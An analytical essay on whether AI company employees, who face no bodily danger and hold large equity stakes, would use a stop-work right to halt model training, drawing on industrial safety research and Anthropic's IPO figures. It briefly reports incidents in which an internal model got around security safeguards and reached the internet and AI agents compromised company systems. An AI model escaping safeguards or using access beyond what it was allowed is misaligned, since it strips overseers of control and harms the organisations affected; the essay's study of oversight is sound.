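# Personal danger, equity stakes and the willingness of AI company employees to halt work

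## Stop-work rights and the two differences at AI companies

Stop-work authority is a workplace policy that lets any worker stop a job that seems unsafe, even if other people are doing it. Such policies are common in oil refining, chemicals and construction, where a mistake can kill people nearby. Since 2023, several writers on AI governance have suggested a similar power for staff at companies that train large general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An engineer who saw signs of danger in a model could stop its training or release without having to persuade a chain of managers.

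Two differences between refineries and AI companies affect whether employees would use a right to stop work. A refinery worker who stops a job may be saving their own life, while a researcher who stops a training run faces no such danger at their desk. The researcher also often has a stake in the company, and its value depends on the company moving fast. How much do these differences weaken the motive to stop, and what could a developer or a government do about it?

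### Refusing a task and stopping a job

The right to refuse is a legal protection for a worker who declines to do a dangerous task. In the United States, federal safety regulations protect workers from reprisal when they refuse imminently dangerous work. The protection covers the worker who refuses, and the job may go on without them.

Stop-work authority is broader, since it covers the whole job as well as the worker's own part in it. It also has less legal backing. The United Steelworkers explain in *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) that no general US statute requires it, so its terms depend on the employer's policy or a union contract. Under the union's 2021 agreement with the Delaware City refinery, every employee carries a card stating that they may stop any activity that endangers them, their co-workers or the environment, and they lose no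 pay even if the hazard turns out not to have existed. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's largest trade association, publishes a page of safety rules, *Stop Work Authority*, that gives the authority to all workers and makes them responsible for their own safety and that of the people around them. The United Steelworkers object that API offers no evidence that all oil workers actually have this authority.

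A 2017 California rule for oil refineries separates the powers more carefully. Any employee may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm, and may recommend a shutdown to the qualified operator in charge of a unit. The power to order the shutdown belongs to that operator, who doesn't need permission from refinery management.

A fire at the Tosco Avon refinery in California in February 1999 shows how little a written stop-work policy can achieve. Workers were replacing piping on a fractionator, a tower that separates oil into its components, while the unit was still running. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, escaped onto the hot tower and ignited, killing four workers and seriously injuring a fifth. Tosco had a stop-work policy, and its managers said afterwards that the workers should have used it. According to the United Steelworkers, the US Chemical Safety Board,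 the federal agency that investigated the fire, judged such policies less effective than good planning. A worker has to invoke the authority mid-job, when the pressure to finish is greatest, and perhaps against a supervisor's direct instructions. Stopping at that point also costs money because it leaves contractors and equipment idle.

### What a halt would be at an AI developer

From here on, a *halt* means a stop, ordered for safety reasons, to the training, internal use or release of an AI model. A *halt right* is a recognised power of an employee or body at an AI developer to order a halt.

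A company may finish training a model and let its own staff use it for research and programming for months before releasing it to customers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate over these stages. Some people inside and around the two companies wanted to keep the most powerful models for internal use only, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all. A halt to release would satisfy only the first group. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

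Partial halts have already happened. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, and that both companies were slowing certain releases or starting them with selected partners, though neither was stopping altogether. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some advanced training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the two most recent cases. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and usually the largest phase of training, for its next model until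 at least January. He described the decision as proactive rather than a response to an incident.

Executives can slow their own company without any special right. A halt right matters when someone else, perhaps a junior engineer or a safety team, concludes that the work should stop and the executives have not stopped it. US law currently gives that person no legal basis for halting it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds that Congress has created no regime for stopping AI systems and that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but confer no power to interrupt. The federal government did cause one withdrawal, in June 2026, when an export-control order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models and the company, unable to sort its users by nationality, withdrew both for everyone. But the order gave no one inside the company the power to halt work. For now, a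 halt right would have to come from company policy or a contract, as stop-work authority usually does.

### Proposals to copy stop-work authority

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models already in use, recommends that developers consider how widely to share the authority to shut a model down. One of its examples is Toyota's andon cord, which any operator on the line can pull to pause production. The framework does not specify how developers should divide the authority.

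*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains a much more detailed scheme, which borrows from both stop-work authority and the andon cord. It is meant for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. A junior member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could have the training run halted at once by a designated contact, a more senior colleague who never interacts with the model and so cannot be influenced by it. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat looked credible, it would go within several more hours to the project's board, which could extend the pause or resume training. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that pausing a single run is technically simple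 and that the delay comes from getting permission. She concedes that a saboteur could abuse the power, and offers a weaker version in which staff may only request a pause. She adds that the existing right to refuse would not be a substitute, because it would let a contractor decline their own duties without stopping the project.

Her design is for a state project, where staff would presumably hold no shares in the enterprise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for existing companies. Each developer should state publicly who inside it can stop the training or deployment of a model, rather than only recommend a stop. Whoever says no should be protected from punishment, as a Toyota worker who pulls the cord is. The pay and promotion of whoever challenges a decision in advance should not depend on the decision going through. Each developer should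 also have an independent internal team with authority to halt any action on a published list, such as a training run above a certain size. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The authors also accept that the theories they draw on do not establish that the measures would work.

They write that control requires a person who can detect a problem, stop the system and reverse the decision, and "who has something to lose by not doing so." A worker on a burning tower plainly meets that last condition, but it is less clear that a well-paid engineer with a large shareholding at an AI company does.

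The two industrial models also differ on this point. Toyota's workers can pull the cord over faulty cars as well as unsafe conditions, so they may be protecting a future driver. A company that copies such a rule may also fail to acquire the habits that make it work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past industrial disasters to AI, argues that a safety culture can make it more legitimate for individuals to refuse to proceed, but warns against treating culture as a component that an organisation can simply install.

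### How employees own part of the company

AI developers pay many of their staff partly in equity. An *equity stake* is an employee's holding of shares, options (rights to buy shares at a set price) or share units (promises of shares later). *Vesting* is the schedule by which promised equity becomes the employee's own, typically in instalments over several years. Someone who leaves early usually loses the part that has not vested.

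Employees may lose even vested equity. In 2024 a dispute broke out over OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing employees who criticised the company could allegedly forfeit vested equity, which might be worth far more than their salaries. According to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that the agreement would change.

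Employees who own shares may not be able to sell them immediately. Shares in a private company have no open market, so employees often wait for a *tender offer*, an organised sale to investors. If the company lists on a stock exchange, a *lock-up* commonly prevents insiders from selling for a period afterwards. Mills refers to Anthropic as having gone public. OpenAI remains private, and in September 2026 Altman postponed its listing until 2027, citing safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The postponement also delayed the day when OpenAI's staff could sell their shares on a stock exchange.

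### The argument

The case for doubting a copied halt right has four premises.

1. Industrial halts are driven partly by self-protection.
2. AI employees face no bodily danger from their work.
3. Their wealth depends on uninterrupted progress.
4. Both facts, the absence of danger and the presence of a stake, influence decisions to halt.

If AI companies copied stop-work rights from other industries, their employees would therefore use them too rarely or too late, unless the design made up for the two differences.

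The first premise includes the word "partly" because workers also stop jobs to protect colleagues. It requires only that fear of being hurt themselves is one of their reasons. The second premise concerns danger that comes with the job, such as a welder's risk of burns. Training a model does not expose an employee to that kind of injury. If the model does harm, it will probably harm people elsewhere, or in the worst scenarios everyone at once. Whether that last possibility counts as a personal danger is a separate question.

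The third premise requires that employees have reason to expect delay to hurt them more often than it helps, but not that every pause lower the value of their shares. Lotz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. What hurts a company ordinarily hurts its shareholders, including its staff.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, since the other three could all be true of people who set their own interests aside. Interests might affect a decision through deliberate calculation, as when an engineer keeps quiet until a tender offer has closed. They might also lead even an employee of complete integrity into motivated reasoning, which means sincerely reaching the conclusion that suits one's interests without noticing their influence.

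The argument is that AI company employees lack one reason to halt work because they are not in personal danger, and have a reason to continue because they hold equity. These two claims are independent. Someone who thinks refinery workers act mainly out of loyalty to their crew can reject the first and still worry about the second. A developer that paid its staff entirely in cash would remove the equity incentive, but its employees would still lack the motive of protecting themselves.

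### Three ways a halt right could fail

**The employee does not see the hazard.** Eleven people died when the Macondo oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Any employee of BP or of the drilling company Transocean could have called a stop. According to the United Steelworkers, the Chemical Safety Board found that workers who do not clearly understand the risks are less likely to recognise when to do so. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Over those months, agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not blame anyone's shares, and the signs may simply have been hard to read. The argument is that people search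 harder for a danger to themselves, and more readily accept a harmless explanation when the alternative is expensive.

**The employee sees the hazard and stays silent.** The United Steelworkers lists several reasons industrial workers hold back, including fear of retaliation, worry about the cost of delay and the belief that the decision belongs to management. Bystanders can fail to act even without such pressures. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, his shirt tightening around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him, and a couple stopped briefly to pull at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The riders had the authority to stop the escalator and no financial stake in keeping it running, but they were not in danger themselves. This is a single case, and Perez also cites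 research in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

**The employee halts work, and colleagues with the same stake overrule the halt.** Whether a halt lasts depends largely on who reviews it. Under the United Steelworkers' contract with the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, if the company denies that a condition is unsafe, the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator, and the worker stays off the job in the meantime. At the Delaware City refinery, a dispute goes up through management to the refinery manager. An AI developer that followed the refinery's procedure would send the halt to executives who may own far more equity than the person who ordered it. Suppose the company had removed all shares from its risk evaluators, the employees whose job includes judging whether a model is safe to train, use or release. They could halt a run with no shares of their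 own at risk, but an executive with a large stockholding could restart it the same day.

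## How far self-protection explains industrial work stoppages

The argument's first premise is that industrial workers stop jobs partly to protect themselves. The main US rule on refusing dangerous work is consistent with this, because it covers people who fear for their own lives. But several transport laws also cover people who fear for others, and studies of repair crews, pilots and laboratory volunteers give a more mixed account of why people stop or speak up.

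### Whose safety the law protects

OSHA, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, enforces more than twenty laws against retaliation, and some of them protect employees who refuse a dangerous or illegal task. The general one is section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. It protects a refusal that meets five conditions:

- The worker reasonably fears that doing the task would cause death or serious injury.
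- The worker refuses in good faith.
- The worker has no reasonable, safe alternative.
- OSHA or another agency has no time to inspect the hazard, or has already inspected it.
- Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer has not done so.

A regulation under the Act protects an employee who must choose between leaving a task undone and "subjecting himself to serious injury or death", and who refuses "to expose himself to the dangerous condition." The danger must be to the employee himself, and a reasonable person in the same position would have to recognise it too. Employees have no general right under the Act to walk off a job because conditions might be unsafe. They are ordinarily expected to tell the employer or ask for an inspection.

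The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At Whirlpool's household appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, overhead conveyors carried parts, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught anything that fell. Maintenance workers cleared the screen, usually standing on its iron frame but sometimes on the mesh. Several had fallen partly through, and one had survived a fall to the floor, before another worker fell to his death on 28 June 1974.

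Whirlpool then forbade workers to step on the screen or its frame. Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, took their worries about the screen to the maintenance superintendent and then to the safety director. When they asked the director how to reach OSHA, he gave them a name and number but told them they "had better stop and think about what [they] were doing." The next night their foreman ordered them onto a section of the old screen, apparently against the new rule. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

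In this case, at least, a judge examined the motive and found that both men had acted from "a genuine fear of death or serious bodily harm". The same court held the regulation invalid, but an appeals court disagreed, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The right was still limited. The regulation did not make employers pay workers who stayed away for safety reasons, or let the Labor Department temporarily shut down a plant in imminent danger. Congress had rejected proposals for both when it was considering the 1970 Act. The regulation let workers avoid grave dangers to "their own safety", according to the decision's official summary, but gave them no power to order the employer to correct the hazard.

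OSHA's investigators have found the test hard to apply. In *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo to the agency's regional offices, Garrahan (2016) counted 165 complaints that OSHA had closed in fiscal year 2014 because the refusal did not qualify for protection, and 138 the next year. She warned that staff had dismissed some refusals for bad reasons, such as the worker not phoning OSHA when there had been no time to. Most of her examples involve danger to the worker who refused: a chemical that made a man pass out, a forklift that a labourer didn't know how to drive, and a pipefitter left to weld in the dark after a power cut.

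In one of Garrahan's cases, however, a worker refused to operate a large machine with many blind spots unless the company gave him a checker to help him avoid hitting pedestrians or co-workers. OSHA eventually dismissed his complaint because he had no reasonable fear of death or serious injury. Garrahan does not say whether it mattered that the risk was to other people, but a rule about exposing oneself to danger does not easily cover concern for others.

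Congress gave broader protections to transport workers, whose vehicles can kill people outside the company. A truck driver may refuse to drive if doing so would break a federal safety rule, or if the vehicle's condition creates a reasonable fear of serious injury to the driver or the public. A seaman may refuse duties if he reasonably fears serious injury to himself, other seamen or the public. Both must first ask the employer to fix the problem.

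The railway statute and a similar one for public transit protect some workers who are not in danger themselves. Employees may refuse to work in hazardous conditions, and they may also refuse to authorise the use of safety-related equipment, track or structures that present an imminent danger. Someone who approves a stretch of track may be miles away when a train runs over it. Of the laws that OSHA summarises, these address the situation closest to that of an AI employee who thinks a model is unsafe to release. Like the other refusal laws, however, they leave a manager free to ask someone else for the approval.

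These laws determine which fears an employer has to respect, but they are weak evidence of what workers feel. A truck driver who refuses to drive with failing brakes for the public's sake is usually protected by the refusal as well, because the driver would be in the cab. Research on how people behave around hazards is better evidence of their motives.

### When people in danger keep working

Fear for oneself is not always enough to make workers in dangerous trades stop when they notice a hazard. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) explored why, through ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping an unsafe task depends on the procedures, technical conditions and social setting around it as well as on the individual's willingness. In their view, a written authority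 to stop needs a workplace that supports it.

In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), the focus groups described some obstacles to stopping work. Workers worried about how others would respond, disagreed about whether a task was risky, or doubted that anyone would find them credible. Experience and job security also affected their willingness to stop. A policy they could cite as the reason for stopping helped, as did support from a manager or team. None of these obstacles depends on whether the worker is in danger.

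Havinga and colleagues watched workers make decisions on the job rather than relying, as focus groups do, on what people remember and are prepared to admit in front of others. During a three-month study of a water utility, Havinga went out with six repair crews, made up of ten operators. Some worked alone from a truck and others in pairs with an excavator. The hazards included traffic, heavy machinery, pressurised water, sewage and, in older pipes, asbestos.

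The crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days Havinga spent with them. Lone operators handed over all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew, sometimes after only looking at the site. The reasons were mostly practical. Another crew had better tools, or the job needed more people, would outlast the shift, or would cut off a large group of customers around dinner time. Once, a job turned out to lie inside a rail corridor and nobody had arranged the required rail observer. Operators also talked about stopping because of fatigue, or to avoid waking people with noisy work at night.

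The operators saw these as decisions about the best way to get the job done, not about safety, and learning when to hand a job over was part of learning the trade. Dispatchers expected some jobs to come back, and a crew did not have to convince anyone that it had been right to stop. One operator said that if you stop because you feel unsafe, "people take you seriously."

The high rate should be read with care because Havinga and colleagues counted every case in which a crew left, or considered leaving, a job unfinished at the planned time with its usual members. That definition includes many stops that had little to do with danger. Stopping was also easy because a better-equipped crew could usually finish the work. When a job was urgent and no replacement was free, the crew carried on. The study shows that stops can be ordinary among people who face real hazards, but not that fear of those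 hazards caused the stops.

Written rules had less effect on stoppages than the availability of another crew. Before hazardous tasks, operators completed a checklist on a tablet, and a crew that could not meet every requirement was supposed to cancel the job or get special permission. All but one of the crews said the day's checklists contained at least one impossible item. Some crews ticked these items, others crossed them or left them blank, and all did the work in much the same way. They reasoned that the next crew would face the same impossible requirement, so handing over the job would make nobody safer. Havinga saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, the rail corridor job, and the operator had called it in without opening the checklist.

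Concern for other people sometimes kept the crews working. They were more reluctant to leave when customers had no water, and they disliked leaving a hole that could injure a passer-by. Some carried on in uncomfortable conditions because residents were pleased with the progress. A worker who thinks mainly of others will therefore not always favour stopping.

The presence of other people can also discourage a worker from intervening in an emergency, which psychologists call the *bystander effect*. A commentary from IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, applies this to stop-work authority in construction. It describes an experiment from the late 1960s by the psychologists Darley and Latané, in which 70 percent of people helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness, but only about 40 percent did when others were there.

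One explanation for the bystander effect is that each person expects someone else to act. Another is that people who are unsure look to see how others are reacting, and when everyone does this, the group can seem calm while its members are privately worried. A bigger crowd makes each member less likely to help, but this is compatible with the research Perez cites, in which somebody stepped in during most public conflicts, because a bigger crowd also contains more people who might help.

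Both explanations could apply on a building site where everyone has the authority to stop work. Since all the workers share the responsibility, each can leave it to the others. The second explanation could affect even people who are themselves in danger, since a worker who sees experienced colleagues carrying on may conclude that there is nothing to fear. The IRMI commentary also describes a construction safety manager who credited a stop-work policy with improving his company's record. He had proposed the policy when he joined about ten years earlier, but he could not recall anyone ever stopping work. That is one manager's memory, but it suggests that a company could easily count a policy as a success without knowing whether its workers use it.

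### Speaking up in the cockpit

Pilots are a more extreme case, because a pilot who ignores a serious hazard may die with the passengers. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examines 172 transcripts of flight recordings from accidents between 1962 and 2018, in which 11,001 people died. The researchers looked for crew members speaking up about a hazard to prevent harm, which is known as *safety voice*. Crew members spoke up in all but two of the accidents, and one of the two was Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed. On average, about 14 percent of the crew's turns in the conversation raised a hazard.

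The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a threat to one's own life produces a strong emotional reaction and that the social consequences of speaking up seem minor compared with a crash. They contrast their result with earlier research in which people voiced only about 44 percent of their concerns, but the two measures differ. The 44 percent is a share of the concerns people had, while the cockpit result required only that somebody mention a hazard at least once before the crash.

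Another problem is that the sample contains only accidents, so it leaves out flights on which a co-pilot's warning prevented a crash. The recordings also do not separate fear from duty, since pilots are professionally obliged to point out hazards and other people's lives depend on them. The transcripts are consistent with self-protection as a motive for speaking up, but they cannot show how much it contributes.

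The accidents show that a warning can fail to change what a crew does, even in mortal danger. On Kalitta 808, the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was losing airspeed. The rest of the crew ignored him while they tried to spot a strobe light to guide their landing, and the plane stalled and crashed. On Aeroflot 9981, the co-pilot wanted to abandon a dangerous landing and go around. The captain asked why, and by the time he agreed it was too late. In 33 of the accidents, crew members repeatedly responded poorly to warnings.

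A poor response also seemed to discourage further warnings. Crews that listened badly raised fewer hazards, but the relationship was weak, with differences in listening accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in how much crews spoke up. Rank also mattered. Noort and colleagues used power distance, a measure of how far people in a country accept inequalities of authority. A rise of 50 points, half the scale, lowered the odds that a junior crew member would raise a hazard by about a third. Junior crew members tended to defer to the captain where the culture expected it, even though their own lives were at risk.

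Since the early 1980s, airlines have tried to improve cockpit communication through crew resource management, which trains crews in teamwork, including how to challenge a superior. Researchers who compared accidents before and after its introduction found that crews later responded better to warnings but gave fewer of them. They suggest that crews who listen the first time need fewer repeated warnings. The comparison cannot show that training caused either change, partly because airlines adopted it at different times. Havinga and colleagues read earlier studies as showing that assertiveness training made people more willing to challenge superiors during exercises, but not that crew resource management as a whole improved safety.

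A better test would include flights that did not crash. *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, by Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, examines 45 cockpit transcripts from near misses as well as crashes, focusing on how crews responded to warnings. For a right to halt work, the response to a warning is as important as whether anyone gives one.

### When only someone else is at risk

People also object to dangers that do not threaten them. In *Walking the Plank*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) tested this in a laboratory by inventing a hazard. They invited 129 people to what they called a study of creativity. Participants thought of uses for a wooden plank and four blocks, then tried out ideas supposedly from an earlier participant. One idea was to lay the plank across two chairs as a bench and have someone sit on it.

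For about half of the participants, the instructions gave the plank a maximum load of 45 kilograms, and a broken plank lay in the room. The plank could actually hold at least 125 kilograms. The researchers also randomly assigned either the participant or a research assistant to sit down, so they could compare danger to oneself with danger to somebody else.

Of the 62 people who received the warning about the load, 81 percent thought the plank would break under the sitter, but only 40 percent objected before the test. In the group without the warning, 20 percent objected. The researchers found no difference between people about to sit on the plank themselves and people watching the assistant do it.

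At face value, this is evidence against a special role for self-protection. But with 62 people split between the two roles, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten or twenty percentage points. Some of those who had to sit also protected themselves silently by keeping part of their weight on their feet, which the researchers' count of spoken objections did not capture. The worst participants had to fear was a short fall, a much smaller danger than burning naphtha.

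In two further experiments, only the research assistant took the risk. In the first, with 69 participants, the assistant sat on a bendier plank with a stated weight limit of 42 kilograms, and 12 of the 28 participants who later said they had been concerned had spoken up. In the second, with 75 participants, the assistant walked across a plank with a stated limit of 30 kilograms, and 26 of the 51 who said they had been concerned had spoken up. Across both experiments, 38 of 79 concerned participants, a little under half, tried to protect a near-stranger, although they had no training or assigned responsibility for safety and were in no physical danger themselves.

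The other half stayed silent even though they had little to lose by speaking up. No production line was waiting, and the assistant had no power over their careers. In the final experiment, people who withheld their concerns worried more about seeming like a troublemaker, cared less about the assistant and felt less obliged to speak. They gave these answers in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may be rationalisations. People who had said nothing might also have decided later that they had never been worried, in which case the true rate of silence was higher.

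About a fifth of participants in the last two experiments misreported whether they had spoken up, more often by claiming that they had when they had not. Weber and colleagues' focus groups depend on workers' own accounts, which is a reason to treat their findings with caution. An AI company would have the same problem if it surveyed its engineers about whether they would order a halt.

### People whose job is to stop things for others

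Some occupations make stopping work to protect others part of someone's job. In a clinical trial, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it if the treatment is harming patients. The members don't take the drug, and they usually see the people harmed only as numbers in a table. Their motive comes from their role, which is to judge whether the trial should go on. The trial's designers often set statistical thresholds for stopping in advance, which makes a recommendation to stop less of a personal confrontation. Members normally don't own shares in the company that makes the drug, since sponsors are expected to choose people without such conflicts.

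Quality staff in nuclear power work closer to the hazard, but often it does not threaten them personally. An inspector who rejects a faulty weld in a new component may be protecting people who will live near the reactor years later. The inspector acts largely out of a formal duty to compare the work with a specification and withhold approval if it falls short. US nuclear rules require quality staff to have enough independence from cost and schedule pressures to report problems. This independence is organisational, and an inspector employed by the plant's owner may still receive shares or a bonus from it. Of these occupations, this one therefore offers the least assurance that the person checking has no financial stake.

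In an operating room, staff can see the person who might be harmed. Many surgical teams pause before the first incision to confirm the patient and the procedure, and a nurse or anaesthetist can object then. They have a professional duty to the patient and ordinarily own nothing that gains value if the operation goes ahead. But they may depend on the surgeon's goodwill, and a visible patient and a clear duty do not always overcome differences in rank. Noort and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues in which the surgeon's manner affected whether medical students spoke up. In their later study of cockpits, Noort and colleagues mention Elaine Bromiley, a patient who died after concerns about her difficult airway went unheeded.

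A Toyota worker who pulls the cord over a defective part has little authority and can't see anyone who would be harmed, so routine must explain more of the worker's willingness to stop. Pulling the cord is a normal part of the job, and it brings help. Crews at the water utility likewise found it easy to stop because nobody treated a stop as remarkable. An assembly worker on an ordinary wage also gains little from one more car leaving the line on time.

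These occupations are better evidence that people can be asked to halt work to protect others than that they reliably do it, since we can't tell from a job description how often an inspector lets a problem pass. It is also hard to tell what most influences people in these jobs to halt work, because several possible influences occur together. A trial monitor, for example, has an assigned role, a set procedure and no shares in the company.

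### What is left of the premise

Fear for their own safety leads some workers to stop work, as it did Deemer and Cornwell, so the premise holds in a weak form. But such fear is not sufficient, because junior pilots have deferred to their captains when their own lives depended on speaking up. It is also not necessary, because about half of the concerned participants in the plank experiments spoke up for someone they barely knew. None of this research measures what share of industrial stoppages would disappear if workers were no longer in danger.

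The loss of that motive probably matters most when every employee has the right to halt work. An engineer who notices something odd in a training run is in no bodily danger, has no particular duty to act, and may have hundreds of colleagues who could raise it instead. A risk evaluator is also physically safe, but the company has assigned them the job of finding such problems. If trial monitors and nuclear inspectors are a guide, an assigned duty can replace some of the motive that physical danger supplies, and a routine procedure may help too.

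The comparison is less reassuring about equity. Trial monitors, surgical nurses and assembly workers can all halt work without becoming noticeably poorer, so their conduct is weak evidence about people who can't. A trial monitor who owned shares in the drug's maker would be a closer match for an AI researcher with a large equity stake.

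## What AI employees own and how a halt changes its value

The argument's third premise is that AI employees' wealth depends on uninterrupted progress. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish figures on its staff's equity for the first time when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Those figures leave little doubt that employees own a great deal of equity. It is less clear that a halt would make them poorer, since a short halt may barely move the share price and a disaster could move it much more.

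### What Anthropic's staff hold

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO). That price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and share units, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

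On 30 September, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The options let them buy shares for an average of $2.91. About $73 billion of the gain was on vested options. Shared equally among the company's 5,300 employees, the total gain would be about $22 million each. That average is a rough guide, because former employees hold some of the options and Anthropic has not disclosed how the rest are distributed.

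Anthropic also pays staff in share units. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that, at the end of June, $23.7 billion of their cost had yet to be recorded in the accounts, to be spread over an average of about 2.1 years. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, employees also receive a special class of shares that has limited voting rights but no claim on the company's money.

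Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 Anthropic employees, or 96 percent of the workforce, held more than $1 million in equity at the listing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Hill estimates that about 600 of them held more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million, but it counts only vested equity and assumes a slightly lower company value. Both estimates come from models built on public information, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the results.

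Employees outside research also receive equity. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job, mostly managing calendars, conferences and expense claims, at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, and told applicants that equity would be "a major component of the total compensation."

### Early and recent staff

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its current staff joined after that. Their stakes are very different from those of earlier employees. Options from 2023 or earlier let staff buy shares for an average of 52 cents, compared with $1.30 for options from 2024. At the listing price, someone with 60,000 of the older options had a gain of nearly $5 million. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told CNN that joining early did more for an employee's finances than being senior.

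Early staff don't necessarily have the stronger motive to avoid a halt. A 20 percent fall in the share price would take $20 million from someone with $100 million in shares and $200,000 from someone with $1 million, but the second person may mind more. The typical San Francisco home sold for $1.7 million in October, so the smaller loss could decide whether that person can buy one.

Recent hires may also have more to lose from a quarrel with their employer, because they have had less time to vest and would usually forfeit a larger part of their equity by leaving. Benson said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they would be giving up. A recent hire who orders a halt may therefore face more financial risk from resentful managers than from a fall in the share price.

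### When staff can sell

Employees lose nothing in a halt on shares they have already sold. In April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer in which selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about $4.66 billion of shares at $25.91 each. Sellers who put the money into other investments became less dependent on the company. The tender price was less than a third of the listing price, which may have encouraged their colleagues to keep their shares.

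The listing gave employees further chances to sell in stages. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first trading day and may sell another 35 percent after Anthropic reports its 2026 results early next year. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that most will then have to use preset trading plans, which fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic has extended this to 60 days for many employees. Companies usually reserve these plans for senior executives.

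The plans make it hard for an employee to sell just before a halt they know is coming. They also make the timing of a halt matter more, because someone with a large sale fixed for March would much rather the company halted a training run in April.

Amodei has said that he could extend Anthropic's pre-training delay beyond January if safety and security work falls short, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company will be making that decision shortly before employees can sell their 35 percent. There is no sign that the sale has influenced the decision. But an employee who plans to buy a house with the proceeds has reason to care about the share price in those weeks, even if the delay makes no difference to what Anthropic is worth in five years.

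Other sellers could affect the price at the same time. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that up to 1.7 billion shares, including some not held by employees, could become available for sale on the second full trading day after the annual results. Anthropic warned investors that such sales, or the expectation of them, could lower the price.

### Staff at other developers

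OpenAI is still private, so it does not have to publish comparable figures on its employees' holdings. Altman said OpenAI postponed its listing because of safety concerns, but Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* says the company wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Until OpenAI lists, its employees cannot use a daily market price to see how much a pause has reduced the value of their equity.

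Google DeepMind and Meta pay their AI staff partly in shares that have traded publicly for many years, so employees can usually sell soon after the shares vest. A halt should also affect those shares less than Anthropic's, because Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, whereas Anthropic told investors that AI tools bring in "substantially all of our revenue". A Google DeepMind researcher who delayed a model by six weeks would be delaying one product of a very large company.

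xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 and also earns money from rockets and satellites. That listing reportedly created about 4,400 paper millionaires among 22,000 employees, or one in five. The count covers the whole company, so it does not show what the AI staff own. The third premise is therefore strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose shares depend almost entirely on AI.

### Shares promised to charity

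Some employees plan to give away much of their wealth. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of theirs, and that the company would match the shares its staff had promised to charity.

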